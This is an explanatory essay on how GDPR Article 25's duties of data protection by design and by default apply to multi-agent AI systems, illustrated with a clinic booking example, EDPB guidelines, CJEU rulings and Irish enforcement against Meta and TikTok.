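# Data protection by design and by default under GDPR Article 25, applied to AI agent systems

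## The GDPR's basic terms and how agent systems pass data around

Data protection by design and data protection by default are two legal duties in Article 25 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. Article 25(1) requires whoever decides why and how to process personal data to build in measures that implement the law's data-protection principles, both when choosing the means of processing and during the processing itself. Article 25(2) requires the same party to ensure that, by default, the processing covers only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose.

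Lawmakers wrote the duties of data protection by design and by default with databases and websites in mind, but these duties now also apply to AI agents. An agent is a system built on a language model that plans steps and uses tools, such as a calendar or a database, to reach a goal. Many agent systems split a job among several agents, and at each hand-over one agent can pass on more personal data than the next one needs.

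A clinic might book its appointments with such a system. A patient writes asking to see a doctor about her knee next week. A coordinator agent receives the request, fetches her record and divides the work among three worker agents. A scheduler finds a slot in the calendar, an insurance checker queries the insurer to find out whether her policy covers the visit, and a reminder writer drafts the text message she will get the day before. All four agents can read and write a shared memory, and a log records what they do.

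Minutes later, the patient receives a correct confirmation. The insurer has received only what it needed to confirm cover. Inside the system, however, the coordinator has sent every worker the patient's full record, including her address, past diagnoses, medication and doctors' notes. The reminder writer needed almost none of this to write one sentence about an appointment on Thursday at ten. No outsider has seen the full record, and the patient has no way of knowing it was shared. Whether the clinic has broken the law depends first on what the GDPR's terms cover.

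### The vocabulary

*Personal data* are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, whom the GDPR calls the data subject. The identifying detail can be a name, a number, a location or an online identifier. According to recital 26 (recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles), pseudonymised data remain personal data if someone could attribute them to a person with additional information. If the clinic replaces the patient's name with a patient number but keeps the list that links numbers to people, the GDPR therefore still applies to its internal messages. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information.

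In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing this definition as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, October 2026) reports that the member states had agreed to keep the existing wording. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position, which was holding up negotiations on a final text.

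*Processing* is any operation on personal data, automated or not. Article 4(2) lists examples such as recording, storing, retrieving, consulting, combining, transmitting and erasing, several of which need no second party. Processing occurs when the coordinator fetches the record, and again when it copies the record into a message for the scheduler, even though no human reads the message and it never leaves the clinic's systems. The definition still applies when a language model does what a clerk or a database query did before, since recital 15 calls for protection that does not depend on the technique used.

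The *controller* is the person or organisation that determines why and how personal data is processed, which here is the clinic. A *processor* is a separate person or organisation that processes personal data on the controller's behalf, and Article 28 binds it to the controller's documented instructions. A company that hosts a language model for the clinic would typically be a processor. An agent such as the scheduler cannot be a controller or a processor, because it is software and both definitions cover only people, companies, public authorities and other bodies.

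An independent public body in each member state, the *supervisory authority*, enforces the GDPR. Ireland's is the Data Protection Commission (DPC). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings the national authorities together and issues common guidelines. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from the Spanish authority (AEPD), treats agents as one of the means a controller can choose for its processing. On that view, using an agent does not create a new party that could carry the controller's duties.

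Article 9 prohibits processing *special categories* of personal data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the provision of health care. These categories are data on health, sex life or sexual orientation, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data that reveal a person's race or ethnicity, union membership, political opinions, or religious or philosophical beliefs. Under Article 4(15), health data include information about health care services that reveals something about a person's health, so a calendar entry that only places a patient in the oncology department can count.

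Article 5 sets out the principles that Article 25 tells controllers to build in:

- *Lawfulness, fairness and transparency*: the controller needs a legal ground, must treat people fairly and must tell them what it does with their data.
- *Purpose limitation*: data collected for stated purposes may not serve incompatible ones.
- *Data minimisation*: the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose needs.
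- *Accuracy*: the data must be correct and, where necessary, up to date.
- *Storage limitation*: the controller may keep data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose needs them.
- *Integrity and confidentiality*: the controller must secure the data against unauthorised or unlawful processing and against accidental loss or damage.
- *Accountability*: the controller answers for compliance with the other principles and must be able to demonstrate it.

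The coordinator's behaviour bears most directly on minimisation. It also bears on storage limitation, because many of the copies it makes outlive the booking.

### One booking, step by step

*From Rights to Runtime*, Navaie's opinion piece for developers, divides a typical agent system into a planner, a model, a memory, a gateway for tool calls and a trace that spans all of them. Personal data enter with the user's input or when the system reads an internal source, and they leave when a tool call passes the gateway. In the clinic, most of the copying happens between entry and exit.

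Data first goes into the *prompt*, the text that the software gives to the language model. The clinic's software assembles the prompt from standing instructions, the patient's message and whatever it has fetched from her record. All of this has to fit into the *context window*, the amount of text a model can process at one time. Current context windows hold hundreds of pages, so a whole record usually fits and the software doesn't have to select parts of it. The prompt can also contain details the patient volunteers, such as that her employer must not know about the visit.

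Language models have no memory of their own, as the AEPD points out, so the software resends the accumulated text at every step. A diagnosis that enters the context at the start stays there until the task ends, unless the software removes it. If another company hosts the model, that company receives every prompt, and the contract and settings determine how long it keeps a copy.

The coordinator next writes a *delegation message* to each worker. This is ordinary text containing an instruction and whatever background the coordinator's model includes. In the clinic, all three messages included the full record. Each message becomes part of the worker's context window and stays there until the worker has finished, or longer if the system keeps the worker's conversation for reuse. The clinic uses a centralised arrangement, in which one agent plans and the others carry out their parts, but agents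 can also work in sequence or without a central planner. Some systems use shared memory instead of messages, and anything one agent writes there is open to the others.

A worker makes a *tool call* to act on anything beyond its own text. The model produces the name of a tool and a set of values, and the surrounding software runs the tool with those values. The insurance checker's call might include a policy number and a type of appointment. If the insurer's form has a free-text field for the reason for the visit, the model can fill it with anything in its context. The AEPD describes calls to internet services as partial outputs of the system. They do not go to the user and are not the end result, so the user and the controller can easily miss them.

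The insurer applies its own retention rules to any data it receives. A call to the clinic's own calendar stays in-house, but it can also leave data behind. If the scheduler writes a diagnosis in an appointment's notes, the diagnosis stays in the calendar as long as the appointment does, and every receptionist who opens the entry can read it.

The answer to a tool call, the *tool response*, goes back into the context window and often contains more data than the question required. If a calendar returns all of next week's appointments, the scheduler receives the names of all the other patients booked that week. The AEPD gives a similar example. An organisation that wants to know whether an employee is on the guest list of an event can download the list, which includes every other guest's data, or ask the organiser about that one person.

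*Minding Mindful Machines* (2025), an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, describes other agents that take screenshots of the user's browser window to fill a shopping cart. A screenshot captures everything on the screen. Like the prompt, a tool response stays in context until the task ends, and from there it can pass into the next message.

The system keeps information for later use in *memory*, a store that developers add to the model. The AEPD distinguishes short-term memory, which covers a single run, from three kinds of long-term memory, which carry information from one session to the next.

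| Kind of memory | What it holds | What the clinic's might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term | Earlier steps and messages of the current run | The patient's request, her record, the workers' replies |
| Long-term, semantic | Facts and concepts, often as a running profile of a user | "Prefers mornings, takes blood thinners" |
| Long-term, episodic | Past events and actions, which can serve as examples | The whole exchange about the knee appointment |
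| Long-term, procedural | Rules for doing tasks, which an agent may refine from experience | "Allow forty minutes for patients in a wheelchair" |

Short-term memory need not outlast the run, but a long-term memory entry stays until someone deletes it or it reaches an expiry date set by a developer. Episodic memory, which is easy to overlook, keeps one patient's history to improve later bookings for other people. The AEPD uses the example of a customer-service agent that stores old complaints to answer new ones better. The controller then has to ask whether the agent needs the earlier customers' personal data at all, and what legal ground allows that data to be processed each time a new customer writes in.

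Memories also differ in how many tasks can draw on them. The guide distinguishes memory for the whole organisation, for one kind of processing, for a single case and for a single user. Designs range from one large repository, where the agents choose which data to use at any moment, to separate compartments for each kind of processing, case and user. The clinic's shared memory is one large repository, so the reminder writer could reach the patient's diagnoses there even if the coordinator had sent it only a short message.

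Deleting an entry is also difficult because the erasure has to reach many places. Navaie lists transcripts, summaries, embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text for searching), caches, partner tools, analytics and backups.

The *logs* also store data, and the AEPD likens them to a shadow memory. Developers and auditors use them to find out what the system did. When one language model serves several kinds of processing, its logs may hold the prompts and answers from all of them, which increases the risk of profiling. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that agents may collect detailed telemetry, such as action logs and data on how users interact with them, which can itself be personal data.

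A rough count shows how quickly copies build up. Suppose the clinic's log stores every prompt in full:

- The coordinator calls its model twice, once to delegate and once to write the confirmation.
- The scheduler calls its model three times, to look up the calendar, to book the slot and to report back.
- The insurance checker calls its model twice, to query the insurer and to report back.
- The reminder writer calls its model once.

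That makes eight prompts, each containing the patient's full record, so booking one knee appointment has left eight copies of the patient's diagnoses in the log. They stay there for as long as the clinic keeps its logs, which may be long after the appointment. But the clinic can't just switch logging off, because it also needs the log to find out what the coordinator has been sending.

### Why this differs from ordinary software

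In a conventional booking system, a programmer writes a function that checks insurance cover using two inputs, for example a policy number and a date. The function sends only those two fields to the insurer at every booking. A reviewer can read the code before the first patient uses the system, and the clinic's data protection officer can approve the list of fields once. If the list includes an unnecessary field, someone added it to the code, and a programmer can remove it.

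In the clinic's agent system, nobody has written such a list for the delegation messages. The coordinator's model generates each message, and the contents depend on everything in the model's context, the wording of its instructions and, to some degree, chance. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, current agents are new in that users supply a task, and neither they nor the designers specify how to accomplish it. If a business asks for a sales projection, the agent may retrieve two years of sales figures and, if these contain errors, look for the information in other documents. Nobody approved these sources in advance. An agent's plan can lead it to access or share sensitive personal data in the same way.

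The recipients can vary along with the fields. Navaie observes that the layout of the processing may change at run time as the system selects different tools, so a data-flow diagram drawn before launch may not match what happens on a given day. The AEPD warns that a single different token, or a delay in a tool's answer, can change the whole plan. The same input can then produce very different sequences of actions over time, which makes earlier audits and tests less reliable. If the coordinator sends the reminder writer only a phone number and a time in Monday's test, that is some evidence of what it will send for Tuesday's bookings, but it gives less assurance than reading the code of a fixed function would.

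The contrast with older programs has limits. The AEPD attributes unpredictable behaviour to systems built without adequate control and does not regard it as inherent in agents, whose plans can range from rigid code to open-ended reasoning. A developer can define an insurance tool that accepts only a policy number and a date in a strict format, which keeps a diagnosis out of the call. Free-text delegation messages have no such format unless someone designs one. Over-sharing can also come from the developer's code rather than a model's choice. If the code attaches the entire conversation to every hand-over, the programmer has fixed what is shared, just as in an older program.

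Human staff also decide on the spot what to pass on, so the AEPD suggests starting the legal analysis by imagining that an office assistant or an outside agency performs the same operations with the same data. In both cases, minimisation depends on how the controller has designed the processing and what instructions it has given. The comparison helps in deciding what each worker needs to know, but is less useful for assessing what data remains afterwards. An agent that shares too much also leaves verbatim copies in a context window, a shared memory and a log, while a receptionist who tells a colleague too much does not.

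## The duty of data protection by design in Article 25(1)

The booking system left eight copies of the patient's diagnoses in its log because of the way the clinic had set it up. Article 25(1) governs that set-up. The European Union's legislators wrote the duty as one long sentence, which has five parts:

- The duty falls on the controller, and only indirectly on the companies that supply its software.
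- It applies both when the controller determines the means of processing and during the processing itself.
- The controller must implement "appropriate technical and organisational measures". The only example in the text is pseudonymisation.
- The measures must implement the data-protection principles "in an effective manner" and build in the safeguards necessary to meet the GDPR's requirements and protect data subjects' rights.
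- In choosing measures, the controller takes into account the risks to people's rights and freedoms, the state of the art, what the measures would cost, and the processing's nature, scope, context and purposes.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) provide the fullest official explanation of this duty. Courts may interpret Article 25 differently, but the supervisory authorities that enforce it agreed on the guidelines.

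Privacy by design predates the GDPR. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, Canada, developed the concept in the 1990s and later set it out in seven principles. Taylor Wessing's *Data protection by design and default*, a law firm's guide, lists several of them, including privacy as the default setting and protection throughout the data's life. Another is "full functionality", which means avoiding trade-offs between privacy and security and accommodating every legitimate objective. In Europe, according to Morgan Lewis' *The eData Guide to GDPR*, Article 25 grew out of a recommendation to consider data protection as early as the planning stage of IT systems. The article is less demanding than Cavoukian's principles because it allows the controller to take cost into account.

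### Measures that have to work

The EDPB reads "technical and organisational measures" broadly, to cover any method or means a controller may use. Its examples include malware detection, staff training, and contracts that oblige processors to minimise data in specific ways. It does not sharply distinguish measures from "necessary safeguards", because both exist to protect data subjects' rights.

The reference to safeguards matters to the clinic mainly because it extends the duty beyond the data protection principles to patients' rights. For example, when a patient is entitled to erasure, the clinic can find every copy of her data only if the system records where the copies go.

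The EDPB treats effectiveness as the core of the duty. Article 25 prescribes no specific measure, so each controller must choose what works for its own processing. Even pseudonymisation may not be enough. If the clinic replaces the patient's name with a number in every delegation message, a leaked message is less harmful, but the reminder writer still receives her diagnoses, so the change does little for data minimisation.

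The controller must also be able to show that its measures work. The EDPB suggests using key performance indicators, which can be quantitative, such as a reduction in complaints, or qualitative, such as expert assessments. Alternatively, a controller can explain why it considers its measures effective.

The clinic could count how many delegation messages contain something the worker doesn't need. Suppose staff check 500 messages to the reminder writer and find a diagnosis in 40 of them, or 8%. They add an instruction to the coordinator's prompt to share only what is necessary, and count again. The clinic would need the second count to show that the instruction had any effect, because the model may not always follow it. If the clinic had instead written code that strips diagnoses from every message, an explanation of the code might be enough evidence.

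### When the duty applies

The "means" of processing range from the overall architecture to details such as protocols and page layout. The time of determining them is the whole period in which the controller decides how the processing will work, and the EDPB includes buying software and services in this period. In one of its examples, an insurance company wants to use AI to assess risks. When the company chooses an AI application from a vendor, it is determining the means of processing and must already consider data protection by design.

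The clinic's duty therefore begins while it is still comparing products. The EDPB advises controllers not to choose suppliers whose systems don't help them comply, because the controller will be accountable for any resulting failure to comply. Its short summary for businesses, *Data protection by design & by default* (2026), tells them to require vendors to show how a product enables compliance.

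Agents make it harder to say when a controller determines the means because, as Navaie observed, the layout of the processing can change at run time. When the coordinator picks a tool or composes a message mid-task, the clinic has not decided on that tool or message. But the coordinator cannot be a controller, so the most plausible reading is that the clinic determined the means when it adopted a design that leaves such choices to a model. Any limits on those choices, such as a list of permitted tools, were part of that decision.

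Once processing has started, the controller must keep its measures effective, keep up with the state of the art and reassess the risks. This includes regularly reviewing what its processors do. If the company hosting the clinic's language model replaces it with a newer version, the coordinator may start writing longer delegation messages even though the clinic has changed nothing. Tests run before the update are then weak evidence of how the system behaves now.

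Legacy systems are not exempt. In the EDPB's view, a legacy system that cannot meet the obligations does not comply with the GDPR, and the 2026 summary advises moving promptly to a newer system.

### Weighing the factors when choosing an agent framework

An agent framework is a ready-made software package for building agents that assembles prompts, carries messages between agents, runs tools and manages memory. Suppose the clinic is comparing two frameworks. One sends the whole conversation to each worker at every hand-over. The other lets a developer list the fields each worker may receive and drops everything else. The controller considers the factors in Article 25(1) together to decide which measures will implement the data protection principles effectively. The EDPB stresses that these factors are not goals in themselves.

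The *state of the art* is the current progress in technology that is available on the market. For a more exact definition, the EDPB points to the German Federal Constitutional Court's 1978 *Kalkar* decision. On that basis, the state of the art lies between the generally accepted rules of technology and the latest scientific research. A filtering method that a vendor already sells would count, even if few clinics use it, but one that exists only in a research paper would not yet count.

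The state of the art changes, so a measure that was once adequate can become inadequate, and a controller that fails to keep up may no longer comply with Article 25. If the clinic bought the copying framework when nothing better was on sale, a prompt instruction may have been an adequate measure. When the filtering framework comes onto the market, the clinic has to reconsider whether the instruction is still enough. The state of the art also includes organisational measures, such as staff training. The filtering framework is no better than the copying one if untrained staff tick every field for every worker.

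*Cost* covers time and staff as well as money. The controller need not spend disproportionate resources if a less costly measure is also effective. The clinic could commission a second AI model to check and redact every delegation message, or have a developer spend two days listing fields. If both protect patients equally well, it may choose the list. The EDPB accepts cost as a factor in deciding how to implement data protection by design, but not as a reason for failing to implement it, so the clinic may not do nothing.

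A controller could challenge that reading by arguing that it need not take a measure that is expensive enough. Bygrave (2017), in *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, calls Article 25 a "qualified duty", and cost is one of the qualifications in the article's text. But the principle of data minimisation in Article 5 has no exception for cost. Even if the clinic could justify a cheap design under Article 25, the unnecessary data in its messages could still violate Article 5.

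The *nature* of processing means its inherent characteristics. The EDPB's examples include special categories of data, unpredictable processing and difficulties for people in exercising their rights. The clinic's system has all three, since it handles health data, its model's messages vary from run to run, and patients cannot see those messages. The *scope* is the size and range of the processing. At 200 bookings a day and eight copies per booking, the log would gain 1,600 copies of patients' records daily. The *context* includes circumstances that shape what people expect. A patient asking for an appointment would probably not expect a reminder program to read her doctors' notes. The *purpose* is to book and confirm appointments, and a reminder writer needs very little data for that.

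To assess the *risks*, the controller identifies how a violation of the principles could harm people, and how likely and severe that harm would be. With the copying framework, the model that writes reminders has the patient's diagnoses in its context. It could mention one in a text message that appears on a phone lying on a desk at work, which would be serious for a patient whose employer must not know about her visit. The filtering framework prevents this because it doesn't give the model the diagnoses.

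Standards and best practices can help with this assessment, but the EDPB says the controller must also assess its own processing case by case. The same comparison might give a different result for an agent that books restaurant tables, since a guest's name and party size reveal little.

The clinic would find it hard to justify using the copying framework unmodified. It could still buy the framework and write its own filter, because Article 25 does not prescribe a product, but it should then include the cost of that filter in the comparison.

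### How Article 25 differs from Articles 5, 24 and 32

Four articles of the GDPR deal with overlapping duties:

| Article | What it requires | Whom it binds | Factors in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Processing that follows the principles, and the ability to demonstrate this | Controller | No general list |
| 24 | Measures to ensure and demonstrate that processing complies with the GDPR as a whole | Controller | Nature, scope, context, purposes, risks |
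| 25(1) | Measures that effectively implement the principles, starting when the controller chooses the means | Controller | As in Article 24, plus state of the art and cost |
| 32 | Measures that ensure a level of security appropriate to the risk | Controller and processor | As in Article 25(1) |

Article 5 governs the processing itself, while Article 25 covers the preparation and upkeep that should make it lawful. If the coordinator sends a worker an unnecessary diagnosis, the message may breach Article 5. Whether the clinic also breached Article 25 depends on what it had done to prevent such messages, a duty it could have neglected before the first patient wrote in.

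Article 24 sets the most general duty to take measures. It covers the whole regulation, including keeping records and answering requests from data subjects. Article 25 adds that controllers must start early and build protection into the processing.

The difference between Articles 25 and 32 matters most for sharing inside a system. The clinic could encrypt all its internal messages to protect them from outsiders, restrict the shared memory to its own agents and keep the log on a well-guarded server. It may then have good security under Article 32 while still sending the full record to the reminder writer.

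The two duties overlap, however, because integrity and confidentiality is one of the principles that Article 25 requires controllers to implement. The EDPB lists limits on access under both minimisation and confidentiality. A clinic that narrows each worker's access therefore helps meet both duties with one measure.

### A duty of measures or of results

If one unnecessary diagnosis reaches the reminder writer despite the clinic's precautions, the clinic's compliance with Article 25 depends on whether the article requires reasonable measures or a perfect result. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final word on what the GDPR means, first dealt with a similar question about security.

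In July 2019 the media reported that attackers had broken into the IT system of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and that personal data had appeared on the internet. The attack affected more than six million people. One of them claimed about €510 in damages for the fear that someone would misuse her data. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had failed to take security measures. On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union as C-340/21.

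In *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), the CJEU held that Articles 24 and 32 establish a system for managing risks rather than eliminating them. A breach by outsiders is therefore not enough, by itself, to show that the controller's measures were inappropriate. Article 24 requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that their measures comply, which would be impossible after a breach if the breach itself proved the measures inappropriate.

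The controller has to prove that its protective measures were appropriate, according to the Court's press release, *Cybercrime* (2023). National courts must examine the measures themselves, how the controller applied them and their practical effect, not just the controller's intentions. An expert's report is not always necessary and does not automatically settle the question. A written policy that agents should share little data would not satisfy this test if nobody had implemented it in the software.

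The Court addressed Article 25, which the Bulgarian case did not concern, in December 2025 in case C-492/23, *Russmedia Digital og Inform Media Press* (2025), or *Russmedia*. Russmedia runs a Romanian website for classified advertisements. In August 2018 an unidentified person posted a false advertisement on the site that offered a woman's sexual services and showed her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. According to the Court's press release, *Data protection* (2025), the first court awarded her €7,000, but the second ruled for the company, which it regarded as a mere host.

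The CJEU held that Russmedia and the advertiser were joint controllers. Because Russmedia knew or ought to have known that users might post advertisements containing sensitive data, it needed measures to identify such advertisements before publication. It had to check whether the advertiser was the person in the advertisement. If not, it had to refuse publication unless the advertiser could show that person's explicit consent or another exception applied. According to the English summary in the Court's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026), this obligation starts "as soon as its service is designed".

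In the full judgment, the CJEU derives that timing from Article 25(1). The duty aims to prevent infringements, the court reasons, so it applies when the controller determines the means of processing, and therefore before any unlawful publication. On this reasoning, removing an advertisement quickly cannot replace a check before publication. Likewise, deleting diagnoses from the clinic's log every night would not replace a design that keeps them out.

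*Russmedia* also brings Article 25 close to the approach in C-340/21. The judges repeated that the controller bears the burden of proving compliance with all the principles, and that courts must assess the appropriateness of measures under Articles 24 and 25 concretely, in light of the processing and its risks. Article 25 thus requires the controller to take measures and to show that they work in practice. One stray diagnosis would not prove that the clinic had breached Article 25, but a pattern of them would be hard to reconcile with effective measures.

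A stray message is nevertheless stronger evidence against the clinic than the hack was against the revenue agency, because the clinic's own system composes and sends the delegation messages, whereas outside criminals attacked the agency. The Court made a comparable distinction in *Russmedia*. The company must refuse to publish an unlawful advertisement itself, but according to the CJEU's press release, it must "endeavour to prevent" others from copying advertisements that are already online.

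The Court's standard for how strict the measures must be is harder to apply to agent systems. Woods (2025), in *Image rights and false claims*, notes that some commentators question how far the judgment applies to other situations. The Court required such demanding checks because any internet user could see the advertisement, the woman might never get the copies erased, and advertisers could remain anonymous. A message between two agents inside a clinic exposes data far less, so lighter measures may be appropriate. The timing requirement, however, follows from the wording of Article 25(1) and so applies to every controller.

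### Whether Article 25 is too vague for engineers

Several legal scholars argue that Article 25 doesn't tell engineers when a design is good enough. Bygrave criticised the article for leaving the methods unclear and for failing to address the people who build information systems. In *The Trouble with Article 25 (and How to Fix It)* (2020), Ira Rubinstein and Nathaniel Good argued that it adds little to the rest of the GDPR unless regulators read it as requiring privacy engineering and strong privacy-enhancing technologies. Ari Waldman went further in *Data Protection by Design?* (2020), where he found the wording so empty that only an interpretation based on the GDPR's purpose could give it a clear meaning.

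The strongest argument for a general standard in Article 25(1) is that a detailed rule would have become outdated. A controller could have complied with every item on a list written in 2016 while its agents copied medical records to one another. A general standard lets the controller, which knows its own system, choose the measures. The controller also has a reason to choose carefully because it bears the burden of proof.

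The EDPB has also supplied some of the missing detail by recommending that the data flow create no more copies than necessary and that access for each processing operation be limited to the attributes it needs. Although the EDPB was thinking mainly of human staff, a developer can turn both recommendations into requirements for software. The reminder writer would receive a phone number, a time and a place, and the log would hold a reference to the patient's record instead of eight copies of it.

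*Russmedia* supports both sides of this dispute. The Court did roughly what Waldman thought necessary, using the purpose of the general text to derive concrete duties from it. A commentary on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, objected that the Court had found highly specific screening duties in much more general provisions. If that is right, Russmedia could hardly have known from the text in 2018 that it had to check its advertisers' identities, and the Court did not settle the question until more than seven years later.

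Developers of agent systems can learn from the EDPB what to aim for, but the EDPB says its lists are neither exhaustive nor binding. The lists also set no threshold for deciding whether a measure has failed when a diagnosis appears in 8% of messages, or in 1%.

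## The duty of data protection by default in Article 25(2)

Article 25(2) gives engineers a more specific target than Article 25(1) because it concerns one principle, data minimisation. The EU text requires the controller to take appropriate measures to ensure that, by default, it processes only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. This duty covers how much data the controller collects, how far it processes them, how long it stores them and how accessible they are. By default, personal data must not become accessible to an indefinite number of people unless the individual intervenes.

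Article 25(2) does not mention cost or the state of the art. A controller could still rely on them through the word "appropriate", and the EDPB applies the factors in Article 25(1) to the design of default settings. Even so, the controller may by default carry out only processing that is "strictly necessary" for a purpose it has fixed in advance. The clinic would therefore need to separate the purposes within a booking, such as finding a slot, confirming cover and reminding the patient. If it names only "running the appointments service", almost any data can look necessary for every worker.

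### What counts as a default

In computing, a default is the preselected value of a setting that someone can change. The EDPB extends this definition to any processing option that a system sets or prescribes, including a step in a manual procedure. So if the clinic's framework attaches the whole conversation to every hand-over, that copying is a default even if the framework offers no way to switch it off.

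The messages that a model composes are harder to classify, but it is more plausible to treat whatever happens when nobody intervenes as the default. The clinic chose free-text messages, put the full record in the coordinator's context and did not tell the coordinator what to leave out. Together, these choices regularly produce messages that contain more personal data than necessary. The clinic could argue that the coordinator's message is an output and not a default, because nobody preselected "send the diagnoses", but that would exempt the least controlled part of the system from the duty.

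According to the EDPB's 2026 summary for organisations, users should have to intervene to increase the scope of processing. The clinic's patients never see the agent system's settings. If the IT manager ticks "full record" for all three workers, the clinic has set a wide default without any patient choosing it.

The same applies to settings the clinic gets from a vendor. The controller is accountable for the defaults it uses, and under the guidelines it should assess off-the-shelf software and switch off functions that lack a legal basis or do not fit its purposes.

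### The four dimensions in an agent system

| Dimension | What the controller must limit by default | Where an agent system sets it | A narrow default for the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount collected | Volume, categories and level of detail | Connected mailboxes and databases, fields fetched, results per tool call | Fetch the policy number and appointment type for the insurance check |
| Extent of processing | Types and frequency of operations | Context forwarded on delegation, text resent at each step, reuse in later tasks | Send the reminder writer a phone number, a time and a place |
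| Period of storage | Time until deletion or anonymisation | Memory that persists between sessions, retention of logs and of copies at the model's host | Empty the shared memory when the booking ends |
| Accessibility | Who can reach the data, and in what way | Permissions for memory, logs and tools | Open the calendar only to the scheduler |

The *amount* dimension mostly concerns what enters the system. When the coordinator forwards a record that the clinic already holds, it collects nothing new from the patient, so a strict reader could say that this dimension does not cover delegation messages, but it clearly covers the choice of which sources to connect. In the EDPB's example, a bookshop uses one order form for every purchase and so asks people who buy e-books for a postal address. The shop fixes this with a second form that has no address field. A developer can likewise write one narrow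 tool for each task instead of a general one that returns everything any task might need.

The *extent* dimension fits delegation better. According to the EDPB, needing certain data for a purpose does not justify every type and frequency of operation on them. A coordinator may need to read a diagnosis once to choose the right doctor, but that does not justify resending the diagnosis in eight prompts.

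For *storage*, the guidelines call for deletion procedures built into the processing and an objective justification for any retention. The clinic's log gains 1,600 copies of patients' records each working day, so it will hold 400,000 after 250 working days if nobody clears it. Deleting entries automatically after 30 working days would cap the number at 48,000. The clinic may well need a month of logs to check what its agents do, but that purpose hardly requires the full record in every entry.

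*Accessibility* also includes making sure that people can access the data they need, for example in an emergency, so a default can be too narrow. If the scheduler cannot find out that a patient uses a wheelchair, it may book too short an appointment. Otherwise, access should be need-to-know, and the EDPB wants access controls along the whole data flow. Its 2026 summary adds that no single person should have comprehensive access to all the data about an individual. The clinic's coordinator, which is not a person, has such access.

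### What agent frameworks ship with

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, a benchmark for privacy leaks inside multi-agent systems, reviewed how five frameworks handle internal data:

- LangChain had no default mechanism for cleaning messages between agents or restricting access to memory.
- In CrewAI, messages between agents carried the full context of the task.
- AutoGPT relied on persistent memory, and any step could read anything in it.
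- AutoGen left privacy controls for internal channels off by default in the configurations they evaluated.
- MetaGPT showed the messages of each role, such as architect or tester, to every agent in the workflow.

The review covers older versions of the frameworks, which developers update often, so it does not establish what a clinic would get by installing one today. It is also brief, and describes how the frameworks work without counting what they share. But none of the five designs restricted internal sharing by default, even though they have different authors and structures.

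This is because an agent that receives too little context may fail at its task, and a framework's developers cannot know which fields a future clinic's reminder writer will need, although the clinic can. If the clinic keeps the default settings of a framework that shares everything, it has adopted that sharing as its own default, whatever the vendor intended. The clinic can check what a particular version does by running a booking for an invented patient with every option untouched and reading the prompt that each worker receives. It would need to repeat this check after each update.

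### Whether "accessibility" covers software agents

The shared memory gives the reminder writer access to every patient's diagnoses. Whether this makes the data too accessible under Article 25(2) depends on whether the provision covers access by software or only access by people.

The argument that the accessibility rule covers only access by people rests on the wording. The third sentence of Article 25(2) refers to "natural persons", and the EDPB's summary describes the rule in terms of authorised people and employees. A program that can open a patient's file does not learn about the patient in the way a receptionist does. If no human sees what the program read, it is hard to say that anyone has accessed the data.

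On the other hand, the second sentence of Article 25(2) refers to the data's "accessibility" without specifying who has access. The third sentence begins with "in particular", which suggests that publication to an indefinite number of people is only one of the cases the rule covers. The EDPB asks controllers to limit who has access and which types of access they have. Access by software can also become access by people, for example when the reminder writer puts a diagnosis in a text message.

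It often makes no difference whether accessibility concerns only people. Sending the full record to the reminder writer is itself processing, so the duty to limit the extent of processing applies either way.

The answer matters when an agent has access it does not use. Suppose the reminder writer could open the diagnoses in the shared memory but never does. It has then performed no unnecessary operation on them, and only a rule about accessibility would directly cover its permission to open them. Even on the narrow reading, though, the clinic would have to show that it took measures to *ensure* that only necessary data are processed, which would be hard to show if the agent could open the diagnoses and simply happened not to.

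### Enforcement against Instagram, Facebook and TikTok

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has applied Article 25(2) in several large cases. In September 2022, it fined Meta €405 million over two Instagram settings that affected users aged 13 to 17 (Data Protection Commission, 2022). Their personal accounts were public by default, and their business accounts displayed their phone numbers or email addresses. Until 2019, a child who switched to a business account could not opt out of publishing these contact details.

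The Data Protection Commission's *In the matter of Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* (2022) explains why neither default was necessary. Meta described open sharing as Instagram's core purpose. The regulator accepted this as one valid purpose, but found that a sizeable group of children expected to share only with people they approved. The registration process did not mention the setting, so a child's posts could reach a global audience before the child noticed the setting.

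Meta said it had designed business accounts to connect traditional businesses, such as restaurants and banks, with their customers outside Instagram. The DPC concluded that children rarely needed this, and that Meta knew its users' ages and could have treated children differently. Meta's claim of necessity also conflicted with what its own security team had told the researcher David Stier. When he reported that contact details appeared in the code of profile pages, the team removed them and said they were not necessary there.

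The Instagram fine covers infringements of several articles, so the total does not show how heavily the regulator weighed the defaults. In the Facebook scraping case, the findings were based solely on Articles 25(1) and 25(2). After the media reported that a dataset of Facebook users' information was available on the internet, the Data Protection Commission (2022) examined Facebook Search and the contact importers of Messenger and Instagram, as they operated between May 2018 and September 2019. A contact importer lets a user upload phone numbers or addresses to find the matching accounts. The DPC fined Meta €265 million in November 2022. Its announcement identifies the tools at fault but does not single out one setting.

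TikTok's settings resembled Instagram's. The Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited* covers the last five months of 2020, when TikTok made the accounts of 13- to 17-year-olds public by default. It also covers Family Pairing, a feature meant to let parents manage a child's account. The Commission's *In the matter of TikTok Technology Limited* (2023) describes the problem with Family Pairing as an unverified adult's ability to control a child's settings. The Commission fined TikTok €345 million, again for infringements of several articles.

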